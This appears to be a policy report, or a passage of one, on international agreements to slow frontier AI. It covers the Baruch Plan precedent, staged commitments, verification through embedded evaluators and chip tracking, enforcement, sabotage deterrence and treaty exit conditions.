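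The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 with important changes. He wanted punishment for violators to be certain, and he insisted that the permanent members of the Security Council should not be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls.

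The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps was the central problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and plants at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end and decided, in effect, when the controls were good enough. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. To Moscow, the plan looked like a way to make the American monopoly permanent. The veto mattered for a similar reason. Without it, the United States and its friends could have used their UN majority to punish the Soviet Union.

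Even a better offer might have failed. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in a closed country. The Americans also undermined their own case by testing two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, the first less than three weeks after Baruch's speech. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that some of this support is shallow or cynical. They also thought secrecy probably did harm.

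A global AI laboratory with a monopoly on dangerous work closely resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal, and a freeze on training would put China in a position like the Soviet Union's. If the United States and China both stopped training today, American companies would keep the better models, just as the United States would have kept its bombs.

The comparison also has limits, some of which favour an AI agreement. China is months behind, whereas the Soviet Union was three years from its first test, so a freeze would lock in a smaller inequality. A bomb does not threaten the country that owns it in the way an AI system might if its developers lost control of it. But the American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, whereas the leading AI models belong to private companies, which would lobby against handing them over.

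### Making the steps even

Breaking an agreement into small steps can greatly reduce the trust it needs. Suppose two countries face the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, in which each gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. If they make a single, final decision, each does better by racing. Now suppose they divide the agreement into ten equal steps, each worth a tenth of those amounts. Each country can see immediately whether the other has taken a step, and stops cooperating for good if the other has not.

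If a country takes the first step and its rival does not, it gets 0 for that step and 0.9 from racing through the rest, which is 0.1 less than the 1 it would have had by racing all along. If the rival does cooperate, the country gets 3, compared with the 1.3 it would have had by cheating at the start (0.4 for the first step, then 0.9 for the rest). Taking the first step is worthwhile if the country thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that its rival will cooperate throughout.

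The agreement is weakest at the last step, because a country that cooperates nine times and then cheats gets 2.7 plus 0.4, or 3.1, while one that cooperates all ten times gets 3. The parties therefore need a penalty that still applies after the final step, or an arrangement with no obvious end. The Baruch Plan also had stages, but the largest American concession came last, when the temptation to keep the bomb was greatest and the Soviet Union had nothing left to withhold.

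For AI, even steps would mean each side giving up something of similar value at about the same time. The two governments could first agree on which incidents to report, then each open one large computing centre to the other's observers, and only then accept a low limit on one kind of work. The calculation relies on each side being able to see what the other has done, so every step after the first depends on better ways of checking.

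The designs can be compared by what they would ask of the countries involved.

| Design | Who must join | What they give up | What happens if one refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Some secrecy about accidents | The race continues as before |
| MIRI draft | The United States and China first, then any state that could train large models | Training above 10^24 operations and much AI research | Without either leader there is no halt. Against a smaller state, members withhold chips and could go further |
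| American pause, then talks | Only the United States at first, with China to follow | Part of the American lead | American developers resume slowly |
| MAGIC and a compute cap | Every state with a frontier developer | All national and private work on advanced AI | The laboratory becomes one more competitor |
| Baruch Plan | All states, above all the United States and the Soviet Union | National control of uranium and, later, the American bombs | The Soviet Union did refuse, and built its own bomb |

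The American pause is the only real limit in the table that one government could start alone, but it is also the easiest for a rival to exploit. The MIRI draft and MAGIC would gain much more time but need both powers from the beginning. Whether a smaller state's refusal matters depends mostly on its access to chips. A country that cannot buy or make tens of thousands of advanced processors cannot train a frontier model from scratch, and very few companies can make those processors. Such a country could still copy a model that others have trained, which is a reason to protect existing models before negotiating about new ones.

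Neither government has endorsed any of these limits, and the case for racing still has more influence in Washington. A serious accident could change that, much as the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the 1963 test ban. If officials had already agreed on definitions and tested some inspection methods, they could then act in weeks. If they had only the September texts, they would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

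## Checking that the parties comply

Carrying out an agreement in small steps works only if each party can see whether the others have taken theirs. Some of the evidence is inside companies, in training records and in how staff use unreleased models. The rest consists of chips, buildings and power lines.

### Evaluators inside a company

Most outside testers see a model only when it is nearly ready for release. An embedded evaluator can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and question employees directly, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

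This access matters most for limits that outsiders cannot check. An embedded evaluator could read the logs showing which model researchers used and catch the developer of the hypothetical model M breaking the nine-month rule. The evaluator could also confirm the number of operations in the training run.

Anthropic let in its first such team in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

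UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish freely. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

Anthropic compared METR to bank examiners, who report to an authority that can punish banks. METR reports to the public, so if it found that Anthropic had broken a pacing agreement, someone else would have to impose a penalty.

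Nobody has settled who should pay for this work. METR relies on donations and accepts no fee, though developers give it access and tokens (credits for running their models), according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Accenture, a consulting firm, also evaluates Anthropic's models, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially. Accenture may meet that standard, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it an interest in favorable results.

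### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of what deep access can achieve comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that it started before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The investigation therefore tests what an outsider can learn from a company's internal data, but not the October publication terms.

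METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. It received scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It compared how fast the scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. They rose about 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

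That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, noted that other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The team also used the interviews and other internal evidence in concluding that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the conclusion.

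Since faster growth in training compute was not the cause, someone who could only count Anthropic's chips would have missed the speed-up.

The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, to avoid helping other developers go faster, it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on redacted material, but readers had to take much of its judgement on trust. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but thought that publishing what drove the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it.

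He has a point, since a public explanation might have sped up the race. But the redactions also protected a commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

METR's access was most useful where it could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company published a risk report saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa found that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public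 learned this on 5 November, 16 weeks after mid-July. If Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier speed, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in seven months.

Redactions had mattered less in the spring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The most likely explanation for the difference is that evidence about why a company is speeding up is more useful to its rivals than most evidence about safety. The parties to a pacing agreement would need to see that same evidence.

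Even METR's unusual access depended on Anthropic's goodwill. The company declined a few requests, the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR also said that the methods it used in a 2025 review would not withstand a developer trying to game them. It could compare one set of company records with another, but it would have had trouble finding a project the company had kept out of its records.

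Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify. She wanted outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could judge whether the investigators were incompetent or too friendly to the company. Her concern applies more to a ceiling on risk than to a six-month wait between training runs, since a date is easy to verify.

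### Finding and counting the chips

Embedded evaluators can work only in companies that admit them. A government that suspects another government of running a secret project has to look for physical traces, and the most useful are advanced chips. Scher and colleagues set out in MIRI's draft agreement how states could find and monitor them. Gan summarises a similar scheme by the AI Futures Project, in which each side declares its compute and inspectors audit it. Together they suggest this procedure:

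1. **Declare.** Each country registers its data centres and states how many AI chips each one holds.
2. **Compare.** The other side checks the register against chip sales, electricity use, public information, its own intelligence and reports from whistleblowers.
3. **Track new chips.** Authorities record each chip when it leaves the factory and follow it to a registered site, which makes smuggling harder.
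4. **Gather the chips.** Any group more powerful than 16 H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.
5. **Check their use.** Inspectors with continuing physical access work out whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later take over part of this job.
6. **Challenge.** Either side can demand to inspect a place that it suspects.

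Step 5 is the hardest technically. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed, while serving customers involves many small, separate jobs. Inspectors could use this difference by limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. But much of the work in the later stages of training looks like serving customers, because the developer runs the model on huge numbers of practice problems and uses the results to adjust it.

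A party that cheats could also hide its chips. Training M took 8 × 10^25 operations, which a site with 20,000 H100s could perform in about seven weeks at the chips' top speed, or about four months at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The chips would cost about $625 million at the 2025 price. With cooling, the site would draw roughly 28 megawatts, as much as 23,000 American homes. A large aluminium smelter uses several times more, so a government could disguise the site as ordinary industry.

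The cheat could instead spread the same chips over 1,250 sites of 16, each too small to require monitoring. Slow connections between the sites would make training inefficient, and MIRI's draft bans research into solving that problem. Inspectors might also notice the purchase of 20,000 chips, unless the cheat had acquired them before tracking began.

As algorithms become more efficient, inspectors must be able to find smaller sites. If training a model as good as M takes 20,000 chips today, it would take about 2,500 in two years at the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimated. MIRI's ban on algorithm research would slow this trend, but more efficient algorithms leave almost no physical trace, so enforcing the ban would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and searches of company records.

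### Why missiles are easier to count

Arms-control inspectors have an easier job than inspectors checking an AI agreement would. Missile silos are large and stay in one place, satellites can photograph them, and their only use is to launch missiles. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year.

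Small inspection errors also matter less for warheads than for chips. If inspectors missed 1% of the permitted number of warheads, one side would have about 16 extra, which would not change the balance. If a country owned two million advanced chips and inspectors missed 1%, it would have 20,000 hidden chips, enough to train M in a few months.

Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, an earlier treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment separated three questions that people often confuse: what monitoring can detect, whether the cheating would matter strategically, and whether there would be time to respond. Detecting a hidden warhead factory a year late may still leave time, because the cheater's rival has thousands of warheads of its own. The third question is harder for AI, and Gan tries to answer it in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

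### How long a pause stays checkable

Gan modelled two countries that agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops improving its AI, the follower loses that main source of progress and needs 12 months to catch up, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for China.

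The leader has those 12 months to discover a secret programme and restart its own. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumed that their compute doubles every six months. Research capacity grows more slowly, doubling every year, so a secret programme that begins two years into the pause has four times the research capacity of one that begins at the start. The follower does not learn from the leader any faster, but it still catches up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The gap between the two countries' models looks the same throughout the pause.

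A response time that was adequate at first can therefore become too slow. If the follower cheats a year into the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who discover the programme ten months after it started are too late, though the same delay would have been acceptable at the start of the pause.

Gan then asked how much checking the countries would be willing to pay for. In his example, each gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps waiting, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. If they catch it with probability p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which falls to 2.5 when p is about 32%. Above that, a country does better by keeping the pause.

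When there is less time to respond, inspectors have to work harder to reach 32%. The table shows what the inspections cost each country and what the pause is then worth to it. A country will refuse to pay if the pause is worth less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
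|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The two countries are no longer willing to pay from month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. Changing one assumption at a time shifts that date substantially.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause holds |
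|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

At month 31.8 the model no longer applies, because so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart before a cheating country could catch up. Equal safety research on both sides makes the pause more valuable, so each country has less reason to cheat and will give up more to keep the agreement. Equal compute weakens the agreement, because a follower with as much compute as the leader relies less on copying and could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

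Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself, and nobody has measured how often inspectors would catch a secret AI programme, so these dates are not forecasts. He also assumed that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive victory. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first if it restarts after the full 36-month pause.

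The payoffs also imply a much lower risk than Gan's simulation, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At 80%, a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible until about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. At that level of risk, the pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is much lower, the countries gain so little from a pause that they will pay very little to check compliance.

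A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard, because it deters only governments that weigh the odds as those in Gan's model do. A government that cheated anyway in the first month would have a 68% chance of success. By Gan's formula, cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, when the pause is worth only 1.5 more than racing.

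The general lesson is more reliable than the dates, since the time a country has to respond shrinks as compute grows in all of Gan's variations that give it some time at the start. The AI Futures Project's scenario has a five-year pause, which would be far too long at Gan's baseline prices. The parties could have inspectors check more often as the pause went on, or schedule an earlier restart. They could also stop installing new AI chips. In Gan's model the time to catch up would then stay the same, and chip deliveries are among the easier things to count. But customers would get less computing power, and a country that cheated could still improve its algorithms.

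A minimum time between generations stays equally easy to check over the years, but a compute ceiling gets harder to police as the hidden site needed to evade it becomes smaller.

### What checking costs

Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, though he mentions an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. An inspector who counts warheads learns little about how to build one, but someone who studies a training run closely enough to confirm that it is harmless may learn how to repeat it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme risks leaking sensitive information. If governments add that risk to the cost of monitoring, the pause Gan describes ends sooner.

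Reporting only a verdict protects secrets and would reduce the antitrust risk, but it gives outsiders no way to judge the evaluator, which worries Cotra. As a possible compromise, two evaluators answerable to different governments could examine the same records and publish only their verdicts. If they disagreed, each side would at least know it had something to investigate. Scher and colleagues likewise want the United States and China each to be able to verify compliance independently.

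Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that held the secrets of several developers would attract more capable attackers, including governments.

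Chip inspections would intrude on many organizations outside the AI race. Universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies can own more than 16 advanced processors, which they would have to move to a monitored site. On-chip monitoring devices would reduce the number of visits, but each country would have to trust that the other had not built in anything else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold there, an accusation the company denied.

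Evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to avoid offending it, even if they take no money. METR published an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's August report while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which counts in METR's favour. But METR's main conclusion was easier for Anthropic to accept, because Amodei had already argued in September that AI was speeding up its own development. Developers have given less access than they promised. Mowshowitz explained in thezvi that even a well-meaning developer finds full access expensive and annoying, because it has intellectual property to protect. The law that Amodei proposed could stop a company from ending an evaluator's access over findings it disliked, but qualified evaluators are scarce, and the law would have to specify who chooses them.

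## Enforcing a limit and deciding when it ends

Inspections deter cheating only if a party loses something when caught. If d is the chance of detection and P is the penalty, racing while a rival paces is worth 4 − dP on average, and complying is worth 3. As with a national law, the expected penalty, dP, must exceed the one point gained by cheating.

If the penalty is 2, a detection chance of 0.8 is high enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth 2.4. A detection chance of 0.4 is too low, because cheating is then worth 3.2, and the penalty would have to exceed 2.5 to deter it. Cheating also becomes harder to catch in time as compute grows, so a penalty that works in the first year of a pause may be too small in the third.

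The penalty also has to be believable. If a cheater thinks the other parties will punish it only half the times they catch it, a penalty of 2 counts as 1, and even a detection chance of 0.8 is too low. A government that expects a secret programme to win the race outright may ignore any penalty that would come after the win.

North Korea's case shows that detection alone isn't enough to enforce a limit. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew about the test, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons because it valued them more than what it lost to the sanctions.

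### Penalties for companies, people and states

A government can fine a company, cancel its contracts or suspend its licence to sell a model. Suspension is usually the most powerful of these because the lost sales grow with the size of the company. If a developer sells $1 billion of AI services a month and has a 50% chance of being caught, a three-month suspension has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, compared with $50 million for a $100 million fine. But a suspension also hurts customers who depend on the model, so officials may hesitate to order one, and the threat deters a company less if it expects them to hesitate.

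Governments can also punish individuals. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country would penalize researchers who did banned work. They cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorized disclosures with fines and prison, and suggest that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The threat of prison is likely to deter a company's staff, even though the company may accept a fine as a business expense.

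Countries are harder to punish. They could impose trade sanctions on one another or stop selling advanced chips to a violator. A chip embargo would hurt a country that had to import its chips, but it would do less to one that had already stockpiled enough for a secret training run or already faced export controls. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an AI agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

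The MIRI draft treaty gives a country accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. But the council acts by consensus, and the United States and China would be its first members, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. The procedure could work against smaller countries, but the United States and China would have to enforce the treaty against each other on their own.

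### Permission to use force

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These include hacking an AI project to sabotage it, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member could also act against a country that has not signed the treaty. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to state publicly what its targets are and what would make it stop. It could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

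One objection to enforcing a limit by force is that it invites war. An American air strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, "would start a war, full stop", according to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, an article about an earlier proposal by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that countries have sometimes used force to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, but have never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they thought had a reactor. The commenter expected such a treaty to be inflammatory and to set a bad precedent.

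Scher and colleagues reply that countries already use force in this way and that most treaties leave the threat unspoken. Their examples include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the June 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. They argue that a written threat deters better because everyone knows what will happen, and that writing it down lets the treaty limit it. MIRI's *Summary* adds that governments frightened of superintelligence might attack each other anyway, and that inspections, a dispute process and an orderly way to leave the treaty would give them alternatives. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to a defensive alliance of former rivals against a common threat.

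This reply is fairly strong when the violator is a small country, but much weaker when it is the United States or China. The strikes that Scher and colleagues cite, including the 1998 bombing of Iraq, were all against countries without nuclear weapons. The promise not to retaliate is also least reliable after an actual strike, because the government that was hit may dispute the evidence. The attacker decides whether the evidence is credible before the council reviews it.

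### Rewards for complying

Members could also be rewarded for keeping the agreement, for example with access to advanced models, a share of the profits from AI or permission to buy chips for approved uses. Scher and colleagues suggest security and access to AI infrastructure as reasons for countries to join.

A weakness of rewards is that a member that cheats in secret also collects them until someone catches it. Suppose each member receives a reward worth 1, which raises the payoff for complying from 3 to 4. If a caught cheater loses the reward and also incurs a penalty P, cheating is worth 5 − d(P + 1), where d is the chance of detection. Complying is then better when d(P + 1) is more than 1. With a penalty of 2 and a detection chance of 0.4, d(P + 1) is 1.2, which is enough. Without the reward, the corresponding value was 0.8, which is too low.

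Rewards deter cheating mainly because a cheater can lose them. Taking away a benefit is safer than bombing a data centre, and other members are more likely to do it. Rewards also give a country a reason to sign, which penalties don't.

The leader would have to provide most of the rewards, though. If the United States gave China access to its best models, China would have less reason to race, but it could also copy them more easily. Sharing profits would not give away any technology, but American companies would probably fight it, and Congress would have to defend sending money to a rival. Access to chips in monitored data centres seems the easiest reward to take back, because the owner can switch the chips off.

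### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called a moratorium on AI development "aspirational, but not a viable plan". They think the great powers are already approaching a situation like nuclear deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the others with AI, so no country would dare to try. The rivals' methods could range from espionage and cyberattacks to attacks on data centres and nearby power plants.

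Sabotage lowers the expected payoff from racing alone. Suppose a successful attack cuts the racer's payoff in the table from 4 to 1. Racing is then worse than mutual restraint if the chance of a successful attack is above one third. But the rival must first notice the project. If it has a 40% chance of noticing, its attacks must succeed more than 83% of the time, and if it has an 80% chance, more than about 42% of the time.

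Deterrence by sabotage therefore requires much of the same information as an agreement, and Hendrycks and his co-authors call for transparency into data centres. They also want countries to agree on how a conflict would escalate and to build data centres far from cities. But a country might refuse to be open if it expected its rival to use the information to choose targets.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is credible between nuclear powers. They think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over a project that looks harmless. But a first strike, which they count among the dangers of a race, would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. By then, the AI might already be out of control, and both sides would be making decisions in a panic.

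An agreement defines a violation in advance. If governments rely only on the threat of sabotage, each has to guess which project its rival will treat as a bid for dominance. The threat also does nothing to stop a race in which both countries advance at the same speed, because neither is pulling ahead.

### How earlier treaties ended

Finke surveyed eight arrangements, including treaties on warships, missile defence, nuclear and biological weapons, and the climate, to see how they ended or could end. None has a test for whether it has achieved its purpose and can stop. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early.

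Several arms control treaties have had trouble with how their limits end. The United States and the Soviet Union gave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty unlimited duration, but either could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, saying it needed missile defences against terrorists and rogue states. Many countries still do not accept that North Korea's withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty was valid. The United States and Russia extended New START once, for five years, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran out.

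A country can sometimes leave a treaty that has no exit clause. Under the general international law on treaties, it can usually do so only if every party consents or the parties meant to allow withdrawal. In narrow cases, it can also point to a fundamental change in circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the agreement's members.

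The MIRI draft has no end date and makes leaving much harder than earlier treaties did. A departing country would give 12 months' notice, during which it would hand over its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment or let inspectors disable them. Afterwards it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Without such switches, these exit terms depend on the departing country's cooperation, but installing them would require each country to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated dispute.

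Finke would require members to give only four months' notice before leaving. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that wanted to stay ahead could leave in time. Finke's notice period lets a member respond to an outsider, while MIRI's gives the remaining members time to make sure the departing member is not a danger to them.

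### Choosing an exit condition

Finke asks for four properties in a condition for loosening a limit:

- **Accuracy.** The condition should be met only when the risks really are lower, even if companies work hard to satisfy it without making AI safer.
- **Sovereignty.** A country that changes its mind about AI should have a plausible way out, since otherwise it is more likely to cheat.
- **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
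- **Precedent.** Countries trust conditions that have worked in earlier treaties.

He considers accuracy the most important and precedent the least. He then graded seven kinds of condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Any member may leave after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
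| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and resilience | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Most conditions for ending a limit can be manipulated. A fixed end date lets developers prepare for the next race and lets lobbyists concentrate on the renewal vote. If the limit ends after a period without incidents, someone who wants to keep it can cause one. Such a period is also weak evidence of safety, because the limit has kept the more dangerous models from being built. If all the major powers must first join a global project, any one of them can keep the limit in place by refusing.

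Progress on safety is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but it is difficult to measure. He describes a safeguard against harmful requests that paid testers attacked for about 3,000 hours, and none of them got past it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that relied on the first result would have loosened a treaty's limit too soon.

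A panel of experts could judge instead, but governments may weigh the dangers differently from the panel. One government might care most about rogue AI and another about unemployment. The panel could judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can explain everything a model does in terms people understand. Finke does not think any single test of this kind is sufficient, however.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The limit would last five years, and the members would set up a new organisation at the start to propose conditions for loosening it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke modelled this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries mainly to research.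 The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI moves much faster, he would impose the limit immediately and leave only the conditions for loosening it until later.

### Ending too early, too late or for the wrong reasons

Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might also leave the hardest safety problems unsolved. Their suggested conditions for lifting the limits include a record of solving such problems over several years and strong controls on misuse. If safety research takes longer than expected, a fixed end date would still free companies from the limits, possibly with five years of new chips ready to use. Finke would make this less abrupt by raising the compute limit in steps.

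A known end date also weakens enforcement before that date. Suppose the penalty for cheating is losing access to shared models until the agreement ends, which is a loss of 2 with five years left but only 0.4 with one year left. Even with an 80% chance of detection, the expected penalty with one year left is 0.32, far below the 1 needed to deter cheating. The parties would need a penalty that outlasts the agreement, as they would for the last step of an agreement carried out in stages.

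Under an agreement that never ends, people would go without better medicines and other benefits of advanced AI even after the danger had passed. If the only way to change the limit is to break it, a government that honestly believes AI has become safe will be tempted to cheat.

Who decides when a limit ends may matter more than how long it lasts. Under the MIRI draft, changing the main terms requires consensus on the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely. The United States might willingly do so long after the safety case for a halt had disappeared, because a halt would preserve its lead. Under Finke's plan, an extension requires agreement, so a country that wants to race can refuse every proposed condition and wait five years. He suggests that approval from some of the members could be enough, but the United States and China would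 each want their own approval to be required.

A treaty that continues until everyone agrees to end it favours whoever is ahead, while one that ends unless everyone agrees to continue it favours whoever is readiest to race. The members could reduce this problem by agreeing on the tests for ending the limit before they know who would gain from a pass, and by having the results judged by people whose pay and careers don't depend on the outcome. Companies should not make the decision, since every developer would profit from ending a limit that held it back.

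## Moving AI researchers into safety work

A limit on AI development works only if companies or governments accept it and somebody enforces it. Researchers can switch from capabilities research to safety research without an agreement or enforcement. If enough of them did, AI would improve more slowly and safety work would go faster.

The most ambitious version of this idea has circulated among people who work on AI safety since 2022. It would give safety research a worldwide monopoly on talented AI researchers until most AI research was safety research, or until someone had solved the problem of misalignment. Its supporters compare capabilities research to burning fossil fuels, because a company takes the profit while everyone shares the danger. They would use several means at once:

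- Advocates would talk to capabilities researchers one at a time and run trials to learn which arguments work.
- Safety researchers would mentor newcomers, who would then mentor others, so that the field grew exponentially.
- Capabilities work would lose prestige until it resembled a job at an oil company, well paid but not admired.
- Fellowships and other offers would draw researchers away, although supporters expect wealthy companies to win a bidding war.
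- Researchers from other countries would move to places with a strong safety community, such as the San Francisco Bay Area.

Critics liked parts of the plan, such as better training courses, but thought it would fail as a whole. They argued that there were too many researchers to convert one by one, that pay, status and enjoyment kept most of them where they were, and that safety research had few places for newcomers. An organised campaign of conversations could also seem strange or even unethical to researchers and lead them to dismiss the subject. The critics also saw no need for a monopoly on talent. Safety research needs enough people to solve the problem in time, and nobody knows whether that is twice as many as work on capabilities or a millionth as many.

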